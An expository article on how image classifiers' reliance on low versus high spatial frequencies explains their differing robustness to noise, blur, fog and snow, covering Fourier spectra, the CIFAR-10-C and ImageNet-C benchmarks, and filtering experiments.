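# Low and high spatial frequencies in image classifiers: why robustness to noise differs from robustness to blur, fog and snow

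## Spatial frequency, filters and the corruption tests

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "frog" or "truck". Classifiers that do very well on ordinary photographs often fail when sensor grain, poor focus, fog or snow spoils the picture. Researchers call such non-malicious damage a corruption. Making a network better at handling one corruption doesn't necessarily help with another, and sometimes makes it worse.

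*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) compares networks of the same design trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. One network trained on the ordinary pictures, and another trained on pictures with added random pixel noise, a method called noise augmentation. Noise augmentation raised accuracy from 67.7% to 92.3% on test pictures with shot noise, the grain caused by light arriving in discrete packets, but lowered it from 90.0% to 71.9% on test pictures with fog.

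Their proposed explanation depends on spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness varies across an image. Smooth shading and large shapes have low spatial frequencies, while edges, fine texture and pixel-level grain have high ones. Noise has a larger share of its energy at high frequencies than a photograph does, while fog has most of its energy at low frequencies. A network that has learned to ignore fine detail should therefore be more accurate on noisy images and less accurate on foggy ones.

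### The Fourier transform and the centred spectrum

A greyscale image is a grid of brightness values $f[x,y]$, $M$ pixels wide and $N$ high. The two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites that grid as a sum of waves. Each wave is a pattern of soft stripes with its own spacing, direction and strength:

$$F[u,v]=\sum_{x=0}^{M-1}\sum_{y=0}^{N-1} f[x,y]\,e^{-2\pi i\left(\frac{ux}{M}+\frac{vy}{N}\right)}$$

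Here $u$ is the number of cycles across the image's width and $v$ is the number down its height. The exponential is shorthand for a cosine and a sine, so the sum measures how well the image matches stripes of that spacing and direction. The result is a complex number whose magnitude is the strength of the wave and whose angle, the phase, determines where the bright stripes fall. An inverse transform recovers the original pixels exactly. For a colour image, the calculation is repeated for each colour channel.

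A spectrum plots the magnitudes (or their squares, the power), usually on a logarithmic scale and with the lowest frequency in the middle. The central point represents the average brightness. Distance from the centre is frequency, and direction from the centre is the direction in which the wave varies. Every wave in an ordinary image appears twice, mirrored through the centre, so a picture of vertical stripes gives two dots, one to the left of the centre and one to the right. On a CIFAR-10 picture, which is 32 pixels across, the edge of the plot is at 16 cycles, which corresponds to stripes that alternate from one pixel to the next, the finest that fit on the grid.

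A spectrum of this kind omits the phase. A sharp edge consists of waves at many frequencies that line up in one place. Shifting the waves relative to each other removes the edge but leaves the spectrum unchanged. So a corruption's spectrum shows how much the image changes at each scale, but not where in the image the changes are.

A low-pass filter keeps the low frequencies in an image's spectrum, sets the rest to zero and transforms the result back into an image. The photograph comes out blurred, with its shading and large shapes intact, but heavy filtering leaves only soft patches of colour. A high-pass filter keeps the high frequencies. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto get nearly the same result by a simple method, subtracting a blurred copy from the original. Flat regions become uniform grey and thin outlines remain, often so faint that Yin and colleagues had to rescale the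 pixel values to make them visible.

The numbers in later experiments depend on exactly how the two filters are defined. The low-pass filter of bandwidth $B$ keeps a square $B$ points wide around the lowest frequency, and the high-pass filter keeps a square $B$ points wide around the highest, so a larger $B$ makes either filter milder. The two filters are not complements, because when $B$ is small they both remove some of the same waves. For example, both remove a wave that varies quickly from left to right but hardly at all from top to bottom, because it is far from the lowest frequency and also from the corner where the horizontal and vertical frequencies are both highest.

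### Natural images are mostly low-frequency

Photographs of very different scenes have strikingly similar spectra. Their power falls with frequency roughly as a power law,

$$P(k)\propto \frac{1}{k^{\,2-\eta}},$$

where $k$ is the distance from the centre of the spectrum and $\eta$ is a small correction. The form appears in *Dead leaves and the dirty ground* (2012), a comparison of ordinary with radiological images, and the observation itself dates from 1987, according to the history in *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025). Doubling the frequency therefore cuts the power of a wave to about a quarter.

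The measurements agree well. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) averages the spectra of 12,000 photographic patches and finds a slope close to −2 over more than a tenfold range of frequency. *Multiscale Relevance of Natural Images* (2023) gets −2.0 ± 0.1 at low frequencies from a single photograph of the Okavango Delta in Botswana. The pattern also changes little when images lose their grey tones. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) describes an experiment in which the physicist Daniel Ruderman reduced every greyscale image to pure black and white, and $\eta$ moved only from 0.19 to 0.20. Why the law holds is less settled. One account attributes it to the range of object sizes, another to near objects hiding far ones. The frequency argument about classifiers relies only on the law, whichever explanation is right.

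There are more waves at high frequencies than at low ones, which partly offsets the decline in energy per wave. If the exponent is exactly 2, the two effects balance so that each doubling of frequency (1 to 2 cycles, 2 to 4, and so on) contributes the same total energy. An image 224 pixels across, a common input size for classifiers, has frequencies up to 112 cycles in each direction. Excluding the average brightness and the corners of the spectrum, the waves below 28 cycles make up only a sixteenth of the total number but hold about 70% of the energy. Fine detail is spread over many weak waves, so a modest amount of pixel noise can obscure it.

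This is also why "high-frequency" is a relative term in this literature. Yin and colleagues apply it to a corruption whose energy is generally at higher frequencies than that of natural images, even if the corruption also has plenty of energy at low frequencies.

### CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard tests, ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C. ImageNet-C contains 75 corrupted versions of the 50,000 validation images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each version uses one of 15 corruptions at one of five severities. CIFAR-10-C is made the same way from the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The corruptions fall into four groups, and each group has one extra corruption that researchers may use while tuning a method.

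| Group | Test corruptions | Extra corruption for tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | speckle noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | spatter |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | saturation |

The corruption algorithms imitate real causes where possible. Gaussian noise simulates low light, impulse noise simulates bit errors, and motion blur simulates a moving camera. Many of the algorithms have a random component, so the fog, for example, differs from image to image. The severity levels range from barely visible to severe.

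*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) calls corruption benchmarks effective stress tests but objects that their categories reflect benchmark design rather than how images form. The categories do not follow frequency either. Contrast is in the digital group and fog is in the weather group, although both are low-frequency changes. An average over "weather" can therefore mix corruptions that would be separated if they were grouped by frequency.

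Two details affect comparisons between papers. Hendrycks and Dietterich distribute ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEG files, so every corrupted image also has slight compression damage. Yin and colleagues avoided this by applying the ImageNet corruptions in memory. The fifteen CIFAR-10-C corruptions in their table include speckle noise and Gaussian blur but leave out Gaussian noise and frost, so their averages cover a slightly different test.

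Hendrycks and Dietterich say that networks should not train on the benchmark's test corruptions, and they ask anyone who does so to disclose it. They allow training on other distortions. Noise augmentation does not fit this rule well, because Gaussian noise is one of the fifteen test corruptions and shot noise is closely related. At each training step, Yin and colleagues drew a noise level at random between zero and a ceiling (0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.4 for ImageNet, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1) and added Gaussian noise at that level to every pixel. The 92.3% on shot noise is therefore partly a result of training on similar noise. The drop in accuracy on fog is more informative because the training noise does not resemble fog.

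Adversarial training goes further than training on random noise. At each step, an algorithm searches for a small change to each image that makes the current network err, and the network trains on the changed image. This aims to protect the network against the worst small change an opponent could find, whereas ImageNet-C measures average performance over changes chosen without regard to the network.

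### Mean corruption error

To turn 75 error rates into one score, Hendrycks and Dietterich first compute a corruption error (CE) for each type of corruption. For a network $f$ and corruption $c$, with $E_{s,c}$ the share of wrong answers at severity $s$,

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}},\qquad \mathrm{mCE}^f=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}_c^f .$$

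AlexNet, an early deep network from 2012, is the baseline, and dividing by its errors adjusts for some corruptions being harder than others. Papers usually multiply the result by 100, so AlexNet scores 100. Lower scores are better. ResNet-50, a widely used network of the late 2010s, scores 76.7 overall, with 66 on fog and 80 on Gaussian noise. Because these scores are relative to AlexNet, the lower fog score does not mean that ResNet-50 is right more often in fog than in noise.

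A network can also have a lower mCE simply because it is more accurate on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore defined a relative mCE, which compares how much each network's error rises above its error on clean images. ResNet-50 scores 105.0 on this measure, slightly worse than AlexNet.

In the opening example, the averages hide a near tripling of the error on fog. Yin and colleagues use their own clean-trained network (one trained only on ordinary images) as the CIFAR-10 baseline in place of AlexNet. Noise augmentation cuts the error on shot noise from 32.3% to 7.7%, a CE of about 24, and raises the error on fog from 10.0% to 28.1%, a CE of about 280. Over all fifteen corruptions the mCE is 98, close to the baseline's 100, while average accuracy on the same images rises from 77.3% to 82.9%. The two summaries disagree because the baseline makes few mistakes on fog, and dividing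 by that small error makes each point lost on fog count more than three times as much as a point gained on shot noise.

### The benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Both datasets are still widely used. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey of methods that keep adjusting a model while it is in use, lists them among its standard benchmarks. In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) report an mCE on ImageNet-C of 76.7 for ResNet-50 and 53.6 for the newer ConvNeXt-base under a modern training recipe. They also report results on three later variants of the test.

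However, papers no longer all test the same severities. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) uses all fifteen corruptions at all five severities. *Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models* (2026) tests only severity 5, to save computation, and *SwordBench* (2026) drops severity 5 because the damage often hides the object completely. Two ImageNet-C scores may therefore come from sets of images that do not overlap.

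Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, make a more basic complaint, that ImageNet-C no longer tests unfamiliar conditions for models trained on images from across the web, because those images already include blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. They easily found look-alikes of the ImageNet-C corruptions in LAION, a large web-scraped dataset, and they report that scores on the benchmark are levelling off. *DINOv3* (2025), a model from this web-scale generation, has an ImageNet-C score of 19.6 (lower is better), against 24.1 for its predecessor DINOv2. The lower score may reflect real robustness, or the model may have been trained on similar corruptions. For the frequency question, networks trained only on ImageNet or CIFAR-10 provide cleaner evidence, though many are now old, because experimenters know much better what was and wasn't in their training data.

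### Reliance and sensitivity

Saying that a network "uses" high frequencies can refer to two different properties, reliance and sensitivity. Reliance is how much accuracy the network loses when a filter removes a band of frequencies from its input. Sensitivity is how much the network's output or error changes when a disturbance is added in that band.

A classifier can be sensitive to high frequencies without relying on them. Suppose every image is described by two numbers, $a$ for the strength of a coarse wave and $b$ for the strength of a fine wave. Cats have $a=+1$, dogs have $a=-1$, and all the training images have $b=0$. A classifier computes $a+10b$ and answers "cat" if the result is positive. It classifies every training image correctly, and filtering out the fine wave changes nothing, so its reliance on high frequencies is zero. But adding a faint fine wave, $b=-0.2$, to a cat image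 changes the score to $1-2=-1$ and flips the answer to "dog". Fitting the training images does not shrink the factor of 10, because it is multiplied by zero in every one of them.

The reverse also happens. Let the fine wave carry the label, with $b=+1$ for cats and $b=-1$ for dogs, and let the classifier answer by the sign of $b$. With the fine wave gone it can only guess, and if the two classes are equally common its accuracy drops to 50%. Yet a disturbance of 0.2 never changes an answer. (One larger than 1 could, so any claim about sensitivity needs a size attached.)

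Real photographs contain some faint high-frequency content, and real networks fall between these extremes. Filtering measures how much a network relies on a range of frequencies, but filtered photographs are unfamiliar to a network trained on unfiltered ones, so some of the lost accuracy may come from the unfamiliarity rather than the missing information. To measure sensitivity, Yin and colleagues add a wave of a single frequency and fixed size to the test images, record the error, and repeat for every frequency. They plot the errors as a Fourier heat map, laid out like a centred spectrum. On CIFAR-10, the wave typically changes each pixel by about an eighth of the full brightness range.

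This distinction matters for the corruption tests because blur mostly removes fine detail, while noise adds fine detail that does not belong in the image. The first toy classifier would pass a blur test and fail a noise test, and the second would do the opposite, even though both could loosely be described as "using" high frequencies.

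## What noise, blur, fog and snow do to an image's spectrum

Each corruption in CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C is a short program that turns a clean image into a damaged one, so we can work out much of its effect on the spectrum from its formula. The formulas and settings here come from YAMLE, a machine-learning library that contains an adapted copy of the benchmark code. This copy works at several image sizes and has its own motion-blur routine, so its motion blur and snow may differ slightly from the benchmark's.

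Let $x$ be the clean image, with brightness from 0 to 1, and $C(x)$ the corrupted one. Yin and colleagues analyse the difference between them. They subtract the clean image from the corrupted one, take the Fourier transform of what remains, and average the magnitudes over all the validation images:

$$D[u,v]=\mathbb{E}\big[\,\lvert\mathcal{F}(C(X)-X)[u,v]\rvert\,\big]$$

*Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (2026) uses a squared version of the same measure. With squaring, the energies at all frequencies add up to the mean squared difference between the pixels (Parseval's theorem), so the spectrum shows exactly how much each frequency contributes to the total change.

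### Noise

Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to every pixel:

$$C(x)=\mathrm{clip}(x+n),\qquad n\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

Clipping sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The standard deviation $\sigma$ rises from 0.04 to 0.10 over the five severities in CIFAR-10-C and from 0.08 to 0.38 in ImageNet-C.

To see why the spectrum of this noise is flat, consider its Fourier transform at one frequency. It is a sum over all $MN$ pixels, in which each random number is multiplied by a complex number of magnitude 1. Variances of independent numbers add, so (ignoring clipping)

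$$\mathbb{E}\,\lvert\mathcal{F}(n)[u,v]\rvert^2=MN\sigma^2,$$

and $u$ and $v$ do not appear on the right. Every wave receives the same expected energy. Under the inverse-square law for photographs, each doubling of frequency therefore cuts the ratio of image to noise to a quarter.

Stronger noise swamps more of the spectrum. In a 224-pixel image whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25 and whose spectrum follows the inverse-square law exactly, the noise at ImageNet-C severity 1 is weaker than the image at every frequency up to 112 cycles. At severity 3 it is stronger than the image above about 54 cycles, and at severity 5 above about 26. For a 32-pixel image under the same assumptions, even the strongest CIFAR-10-C noise is stronger than the image only in the corners of the spectrum, so some of the fine detail survives.

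Shot noise is stronger in bright areas because its variance is the pixel's brightness divided by a constant. That constant is 50 at CIFAR-10-C severity 5, so a mid-grey pixel gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a darker pixel gets less. The spectrum is still flat, because the argument above holds for independent pixels even when their variances differ. Impulse noise replaces a share of the pixel values with black or white, from 1% to 7% on CIFAR-10-C and from 3% to 27% on ImageNet-C. The replaced values contain nothing of the original image, so impulse noise at its strongest setting also lowers the average contrast by 27%.

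### Blur

A uniform blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. In the Fourier transform this becomes a multiplication, with a separate factor for each frequency:

$$\mathcal{F}(C(x))=H\cdot\mathcal{F}(x),\qquad H(k)\approx e^{-2\pi^2 s^2k^2/N^2}$$

The factor $H$ shown here describes Gaussian blur of width $s$ pixels on an image $N$ pixels across, where $k$ is the frequency in cycles across the image. At CIFAR-10-C severity 5, the width is 1 pixel. A wave of 2 cycles keeps 93% of its strength, one of 4 cycles 73%, one of 8 cycles 29%, and one of 16 cycles about 1%. The blur weakens the patterns already in the image and adds no new ones.

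The difference image then has the spectrum $(H-1)\,\mathcal{F}(x)$. This is small at low frequencies, where $H$ is close to 1, and at very high frequencies, where the photograph has little energy. For an inverse-square spectrum, the largest change per wave is at about $N/(4s)$ cycles. For the strongest CIFAR-10-C blur, this is 8 cycles, the middle of the frequency range. On ImageNet-C, where $s$ runs from 1 to 6 pixels, the peak moves from 56 cycles at severity 1 to about 9 at severity 5. By this measure, strong blur on a large image is mostly a low-frequency change, though it also removes nearly all the fine detail.

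The four blurs in the main test are more complicated than Gaussian blur. Defocus blur averages over a small disk. Motion blur averages along a line, so it removes waves that vary along the direction of movement and leaves those that vary across it. Zoom blur averages progressively magnified copies of the image. This smears the edges of the frame much more than the centre, so no single factor $H$ describes it.

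Glass blur is made by blurring an image slightly, swapping pixels with close neighbours at random, and blurring again. On the small images of CIFAR-10-C, the blur widths are only 0.05 to 0.4 pixels, so most of the damage comes from the swaps, which break up edges and add fine-grained disorder. A network that ignores fine detail could benefit here for the same reason it does with noise.

### Fog

The fog program makes a random haze pattern $p$, with values from 0 to 1, adds it to the image at strength $c$, and rescales the result so that it is no brighter than the brightest pixel $m$ of the original:

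$$C(x)=\frac{m}{m+c}\,(x+c\,p)$$

Rearranging the terms gives a simpler description:

$$C(x)=(1-w)\,x+w\,m\,p,\qquad w=\frac{c}{m+c}$$

Fog is a weighted average of the photograph and a haze pattern. If the brightest pixel is pure white, the weight on the haze rises from 0.17 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10-C and from 0.60 to 0.75 on ImageNet-C. Another adapted copy of the code, on Hugging Face, has the same first three settings for ImageNet-C.

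The haze comes from the diamond-square algorithm, a method for generating artificial landscapes. It starts from a coarse grid, fills in each midpoint with the average of its neighbours plus a random displacement, then halves the spacing and repeats with smaller displacements. In the benchmark code, each halving shrinks the displacement by a factor between about 2 (ImageNet-C severity 5) and 9 (the mildest fog on CIFAR-10-C), so each finer scale adds at most about a quarter of the energy of the scale before. Even the roughest fog is therefore smoother than a typical photograph, in which each doubling of frequency contributes about the same energy.

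The haze accounts for the bright centre of fog's difference spectrum, but fog also weakens the photograph at every frequency, because the factor $1-w$ multiplies the entire image, including its finest detail. At ImageNet-C severity 5, edges and textures keep only a quarter of their strength. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) repeats the analysis of Yin and colleagues on a logarithmic scale, which shows the high-frequency part of fog that would otherwise be invisible in the plot.

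The contrast corruption makes the same kind of cut without adding haze. It multiplies each pixel's distance from the image's average colour by a fixed factor, which falls to 0.15 at CIFAR-10-C severity 5 and 0.05 on ImageNet-C. Nothing else changes until the pixel values are rounded. The difference image is a scaled negative of the photograph with the average removed, so its spectrum has the same shape as the photograph's. Contrast weakens low and high frequencies by the same proportion, and it counts as a low-frequency corruption mostly because photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies.

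### Snow

Snow has two ingredients. The first whitens the whole image, and the second adds bright streaks:

$$C(x)=\mathrm{clip}\big(\beta x+(1-\beta)\max(x,\;1.5\,g+0.5)+s_1+s_2\big)$$

Here $g$ is the greyscale version of the image, $s_1$ is a layer of streaks and $s_2$ is the same layer turned upside down. The setting $\beta$ falls from 0.95 to 0.80 on CIFAR-10-C and from 0.80 to 0.55 on ImageNet-C.

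For a grey pixel the whitening simplifies to $(1.5-0.5\beta)\,x+0.5(1-\beta)$. The multiplier on $x$ is greater than 1, so the whitening slightly increases contrast between greys, whereas fog reduces it. The damage comes from clipping, which at the strongest ImageNet-C setting turns every grey brighter than about 0.63 pure white before any flakes are added, erasing any detail in those areas. Colours also fade, because the differences between a pixel's red, green and blue values mostly shrink by the factor $\beta$.

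The program makes the streaks by drawing a random number for each pixel, enlarging the resulting pattern in some settings, deleting all but the highest values and applying motion blur at an angle within 45 degrees of vertical. At CIFAR-10-C severity 1, only about one pixel in 160 starts a flake. At severity 5, the blur kernel is 29 pixels long on a 32-by-32-pixel image, so a streak can cross almost the whole picture. A long, thin streak varies slowly along its length and quickly across it, so its spectrum is a band through the centre, at right angles to the streak, that extends to high frequencies.

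Snow's whitening changes the lowest frequencies, its streaks change a broad range of others, and clipping removes detail in bright areas. The relative size of these effects varies with the setting and the photograph.

| Corruption | Setting | CIFAR-10-C, severity 1 to 5 | ImageNet-C, severity 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | standard deviation | 0.04 to 0.10 | 0.08 to 0.38 |
| Gaussian blur | width in pixels | 0.4 to 1 | 1 to 6 |
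| Fog | weight on the haze, for $m=1$ | 0.17 to 0.60 | 0.60 to 0.75 |
| Snow | $\beta$ in the whitening step | 0.95 to 0.80 | 0.80 to 0.55 |

The same severity number corresponds to different corruption strengths on the two benchmarks. The haze and the whitening are as strong at ImageNet-C's lowest severity as at CIFAR-10-C's highest. The blurs differ in pixels but are similar relative to image size, because 6 pixels on a 224-pixel image and 1 pixel on a 32-pixel image are both about 3% of the width.

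### The fraction of energy at high frequency

To compare corruptions on one scale, Yin and colleagues reduce each difference spectrum to a single number:

$$\text{high-frequency fraction}=\frac{\lVert H_{27}(C(X)-X)\rVert^2}{\lVert C(X)-X\rVert^2}$$

$H_{27}$ is a high-pass filter of bandwidth 27. The paper averages each corruption's fraction over all validation images and all five severities, then plots it against the change in a network's accuracy on that corruption.

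On a 32-pixel image, the filter keeps only waves with at least 3 cycles both across and down. These make up 729 of the 1,024 points in the spectrum, so noise with a perfectly flat spectrum scores about 0.71 rather than 1. An image with an exact inverse-square spectrum scores a little over 0.25, excluding its average brightness, and a pure contrast cut gets the same score. The measure's useful range is therefore fairly narrow, and its "high" band includes waves that many people would call medium.

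The filter's square shape also affects the measurement for snow. A perfectly vertical streak from the top of the image to the bottom varies only from left to right, so the filter discards all of the streak's energy, however thin the streak is. The fraction can therefore understate how much fine detail snow adds.

Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, apply the same method to ImageNet-C with a circular filter, which treats all directions alike. They average the spectra over 5,000 test images at severity 1. As in the CIFAR-10 results, noise and blur have relatively more energy far from the centre than fog, frost, brightness and contrast do. However, the change from blur lies at higher frequencies at severity 1 than at any other severity, so the result might well differ at severity 5. Saikia et al. warn that the plots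 may include artefacts from storing the benchmark's images as JPEGs.

### Low, medium and high groups

Many papers go one step further and sort the corruptions into three groups. *Models Out of Line* (2022) and *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) both sort the fifteen main corruptions of CIFAR-10-C in the same way:

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Low | snow, frost, fog, brightness, contrast |
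| Medium | motion, zoom, defocus and glass blur, elastic distortion, JPEG compression, pixelation |
| High | Gaussian, shot and impulse noise |

*Models Out of Line* also places CIFAR-10.1, a second test set of ordinary photographs, in the low-frequency group. These photographs have no clean originals to subtract, so the paper compares the average spectrum of each class in CIFAR-10.1 with that of the same class in CIFAR-10.

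The corruptions at either end of this grouping are fairly well settled, but papers classify those in the middle differently. *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (2021) moves JPEG compression and pixelation to the high group. *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers* (2022) treats glass blur as a high-frequency corruption, like Gaussian and shot noise, which fits the pixel swaps in the glass blur code. *Robust Image Classification Using A Low-Pass Activation Function and DCT Augmentation* (2020) puts blur in the low group because blur removes high frequencies and leaves an image dominated by low ones.

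These papers mostly agree on the facts but differ in whether they measure the spectrum of the change to an image or the spectrum of the resulting image. The first is a poor guide to the second. For example, blur changes medium and high frequencies, so a blurred picture has mostly low frequencies left. *FSANet* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by comparing the energy above half the maximum frequency before and after each degradation, across 100 images. Blur and JPEG compression reduce that energy, while noise, rain and low light increase it.

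*Robust Classification by Coupling Data Mollification with Label Smoothing* (2024) measures how much each corruption changes an image's spectrum on average. It uses a cosine transform, which is similar to the Fourier transform, on 10,000 images from TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Noise changes all frequencies equally. The change from blur falls exponentially as frequency rises, and weather corruptions follow a similar pattern, mostly affecting low frequencies. This evidence counts against grouping noise and blur together as "high-frequency" corruptions, because blur's effect is closer to that of weather.

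### What an average spectrum leaves out

A difference spectrum does not show whether a corruption removed evidence the network could use or added a distracting pattern. Erasing a fine wave of strength 1 from an image gives a difference of strength 1 at that wave's frequency, and so does adding an unrelated wave of the same frequency and strength to an image that had none.

A plot of magnitudes also leaves out position and phase. Faint grain all over a picture and a single bright dot can have the same flat spectrum, but the dot matters only if it covers something important. The haze in fog has connected clouds and clear gaps, which depend on how the phases of its waves line up. To test whether the spectrum alone was enough, Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the average spectrum of fog. The network's accuracy on real fog fell.

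The effect of some corruptions also depends on the image. Gaussian noise is the same whatever the photograph shows, apart from clipping. Blur leaves a blank wall unchanged but removes fine detail from a picture of grass, and snow erases detail on a white dog but not on a black one. Averaging over thousands of images hides these differences, although the network classifies each image separately.

Direction matters less, at least in one setting. *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* reduces each spectrum to a few rings around the centre and discards direction. In a trial on 100 samples, keeping direction added little predictive power overall. Discarding it could lose more for a single motion-blurred photograph, whose damage all lies in one direction.

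### A two-band classifier

An example with made-up numbers shows how these differences could affect a network. Suppose each image has only two measurements, and for an image of the correct class they are 10 in the low band and 1 in the high band, which mimics the imbalance in photographs. A classifier multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds the results, and is right whenever the total is positive.

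Classifier A has weights (0.1, 1), so it gets half of its score from each band. Classifier B has weights (0.2, 0) and uses only the low band. On a clean image both score 2.

| Condition | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 2 | 2 |
| Noise of standard deviation 1 in each band | 2, give or take about 1.0 | 2, give or take 0.2 |
| Blur that removes 90% of the high band | 1.1 | 2 |
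| Fog that subtracts 5 from the low band | 1.5 | 1 |

Under noise, A's score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.1^2+1^2}\approx 1.0$, and A is wrong about 2% of the time. B would be wrong only if noise shifted its score by ten standard deviations. The noise is equally strong in both bands, but A gives the high band a weight of 1 to use its weak signal, so the noise in that band reaches the score at full strength. A's errors under noise therefore come from its *sensitivity* to high frequencies, as defined in the previous section.

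Blur hurts A because it removes nine tenths of the evidence that A takes from the high band. Unlike noise, it adds nothing random to the image. Reliance on low frequencies should therefore help with both noise and blur, but for separate reasons, and a training method could fix one problem without the other. For example, a network might learn to suppress random grain but still need sharp edges to recognise a bird.

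Real networks may also be better at removing added high-frequency energy than at restoring what is lost. *FSANet* passed 250 clean and degraded images through the frozen first stage of a segmentation network, which labels regions of an image instead of the whole. That stage removed most of the high-frequency energy added by noise (a correlation of −0.81), but the loss caused by blur carried through to its output (+0.56). A linear classifier with fixed weights can't adapt to its input in this way, so the example probably exaggerates the damage from noise for some networks.

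Fog reverses the order. B's score comes entirely from the band that the haze disturbs, so it falls to 1. A also uses high frequencies, which the haze leaves intact, so its score falls only to 1.5. If the haze subtracted 12 instead of 5, B would score −0.4 and be wrong, while A would score 0.8 and be right. Relying on low frequencies should therefore hurt a classifier in fog.

This prediction is weaker than the ones for noise and blur because it ignores the fact that fog also reduces contrast. If the fog halves the high band too, A also drops to 1 and loses its advantage. A pure contrast cut that halves both bands brings both classifiers to exactly 1, so on this model, low-frequency reliance should do no particular harm on the contrast corruption. If a low-frequency network does much worse there, the model is missing something, such as thresholds inside the network that a faint signal fails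 to cross.

In the example, either A or B could keep the higher score under snow, depending on where the settings fall within the code's range. If whitening takes 5 from the low band, A keeps the higher score only if the streaks take less than 0.5 from the high band. The usual "low" label for snow is not enough to predict which outcome occurs.

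## Measuring which frequencies clean-trained classifiers use

The two-band classifiers in the last section have two weights each, so their weights show which frequencies they use. A real network has millions of weights, so researchers have to find out by changing its input and recording how its predictions change. The networks in this section are clean-trained unless otherwise noted.

### Training and testing on filtered images

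When researchers filter training and test images in the same way, the network never sees the removed frequencies, so its accuracy shows how much the remaining ones reveal about the label. Yin and colleagues did this on ImageNet with very heavy filters. Networks correctly classified more than 30% of images when only the lowest frequencies were left, which look like blobs of colour, and 50% when only the highest were left, which look almost blank. Random guessing would score 0.1%, and the same group's ResNet-50 scores 76% on unfiltered images.

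So both bands contain a lot of information about the label, much of it in a form that people can't use. We can't rank the bands by these two scores, because the filters may not be equally severe. But Yin and colleagues report that accuracy drops much faster as they remove low frequencies than as they remove high ones. They also suggest that networks are fragile because many features of a photograph predict its label, and ordinary training doesn't penalize a network for using the ones that a corruption would destroy.

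Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, filtered only the training images. A ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 images with nothing above 5 cycles classified 86.6% of ordinary test images correctly. Training on the band from 5 to 10 cycles gave 33.8%, and training on frequencies above 10 cycles gave 15.3%, when guessing gives 10%. The two low scores are weak evidence of how informative those bands are, because neither network was trained on the strong low-frequency content of ordinary photographs. The high score shows that the lowest frequencies are nearly enough to learn the task, even though a circle of radius 5 covers only 81 of the 1,024 points in the spectrum.

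### Removing frequencies from the test images

A frequency band can contain useful information that a given network doesn't use. To measure how much a network relies on a band, experimenters train it on ordinary images and filter only the test images. Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, did this with convolutional networks, which slide small grids of weights across the image and were then the standard design. They removed every wave above 11 cycles from the CIFAR-10 test images, a cutoff they chose so that people could still recognise the objects easily. Error rose from 5.2% to 23.4% for a 200-layer network and from 5.5% to 25.8% for a 92-layer network, so depth made little difference.

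They ran the same test on SVHN, a set of small photographs of house-number digits, with a much harsher cutoff of 4.25 cycles. This filter removed about 94% of the points in the spectrum, but the error rose only from 1.9% to 8.3%. Recognising a digit takes much less fine detail than telling a cat from a dog.

Jo and Bengio conclude that networks learn superficial patterns shared by the training and test sets, and do not learn what the objects are. The first claim is well supported, since a modest filter that barely affects human recognition quadruples the networks' error. The experiment does not establish the second, because the outline of a frog's leg also has energy above 11 cycles, and a network that uses it is not necessarily using anything superficial.

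Krishnamachari and colleagues repeated the test six years later with a ResNet-50 and stronger filters. Their ImageNet figures come from a 25-class subset.

| Dataset | Accuracy, unfiltered | Accuracy after low-pass filtering (highest frequency kept, in cycles) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 78.1% (11), 24.9% (7), 18.6% (5) |
| CIFAR-100, with 100 classes | 76.2% | 49.7% (11), 14.1% (7), 6.6% (5) |
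| ImageNet subset | 84.6% | 77.2% (37), 54.2% (20) |

The CIFAR-10 result at 11 cycles is close to Jo and Bengio's. Three other designs (EfficientNet, MobileNet and DenseNet) scored between 70% and 76% at 11 cycles and between 16% and 24% at 5 cycles. The 37-cycle filter on ImageNet and the 5-cycle filter on CIFAR-10 both keep about a third of the frequency range, but the network's accuracy falls by 7 points on ImageNet and 76 on CIFAR-10.

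This table and the previous experiment together show that a network trained on the frequencies below 5 cycles classifies 86.6% of ordinary pictures correctly, while a network trained on ordinary pictures classifies 18.6% correctly when given only those frequencies. The second network had the coarse information during training, but it learned to classify in a way that fails without the higher frequencies.

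In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) similarly split images at a chosen radius and also found that networks pick up high-frequency content that people can barely see. In a summary of the work, Wang (2020) attributes this to the data. Some high-frequency content in any finite dataset is correlated with the label, and training gives a network no information about which content people would ignore.

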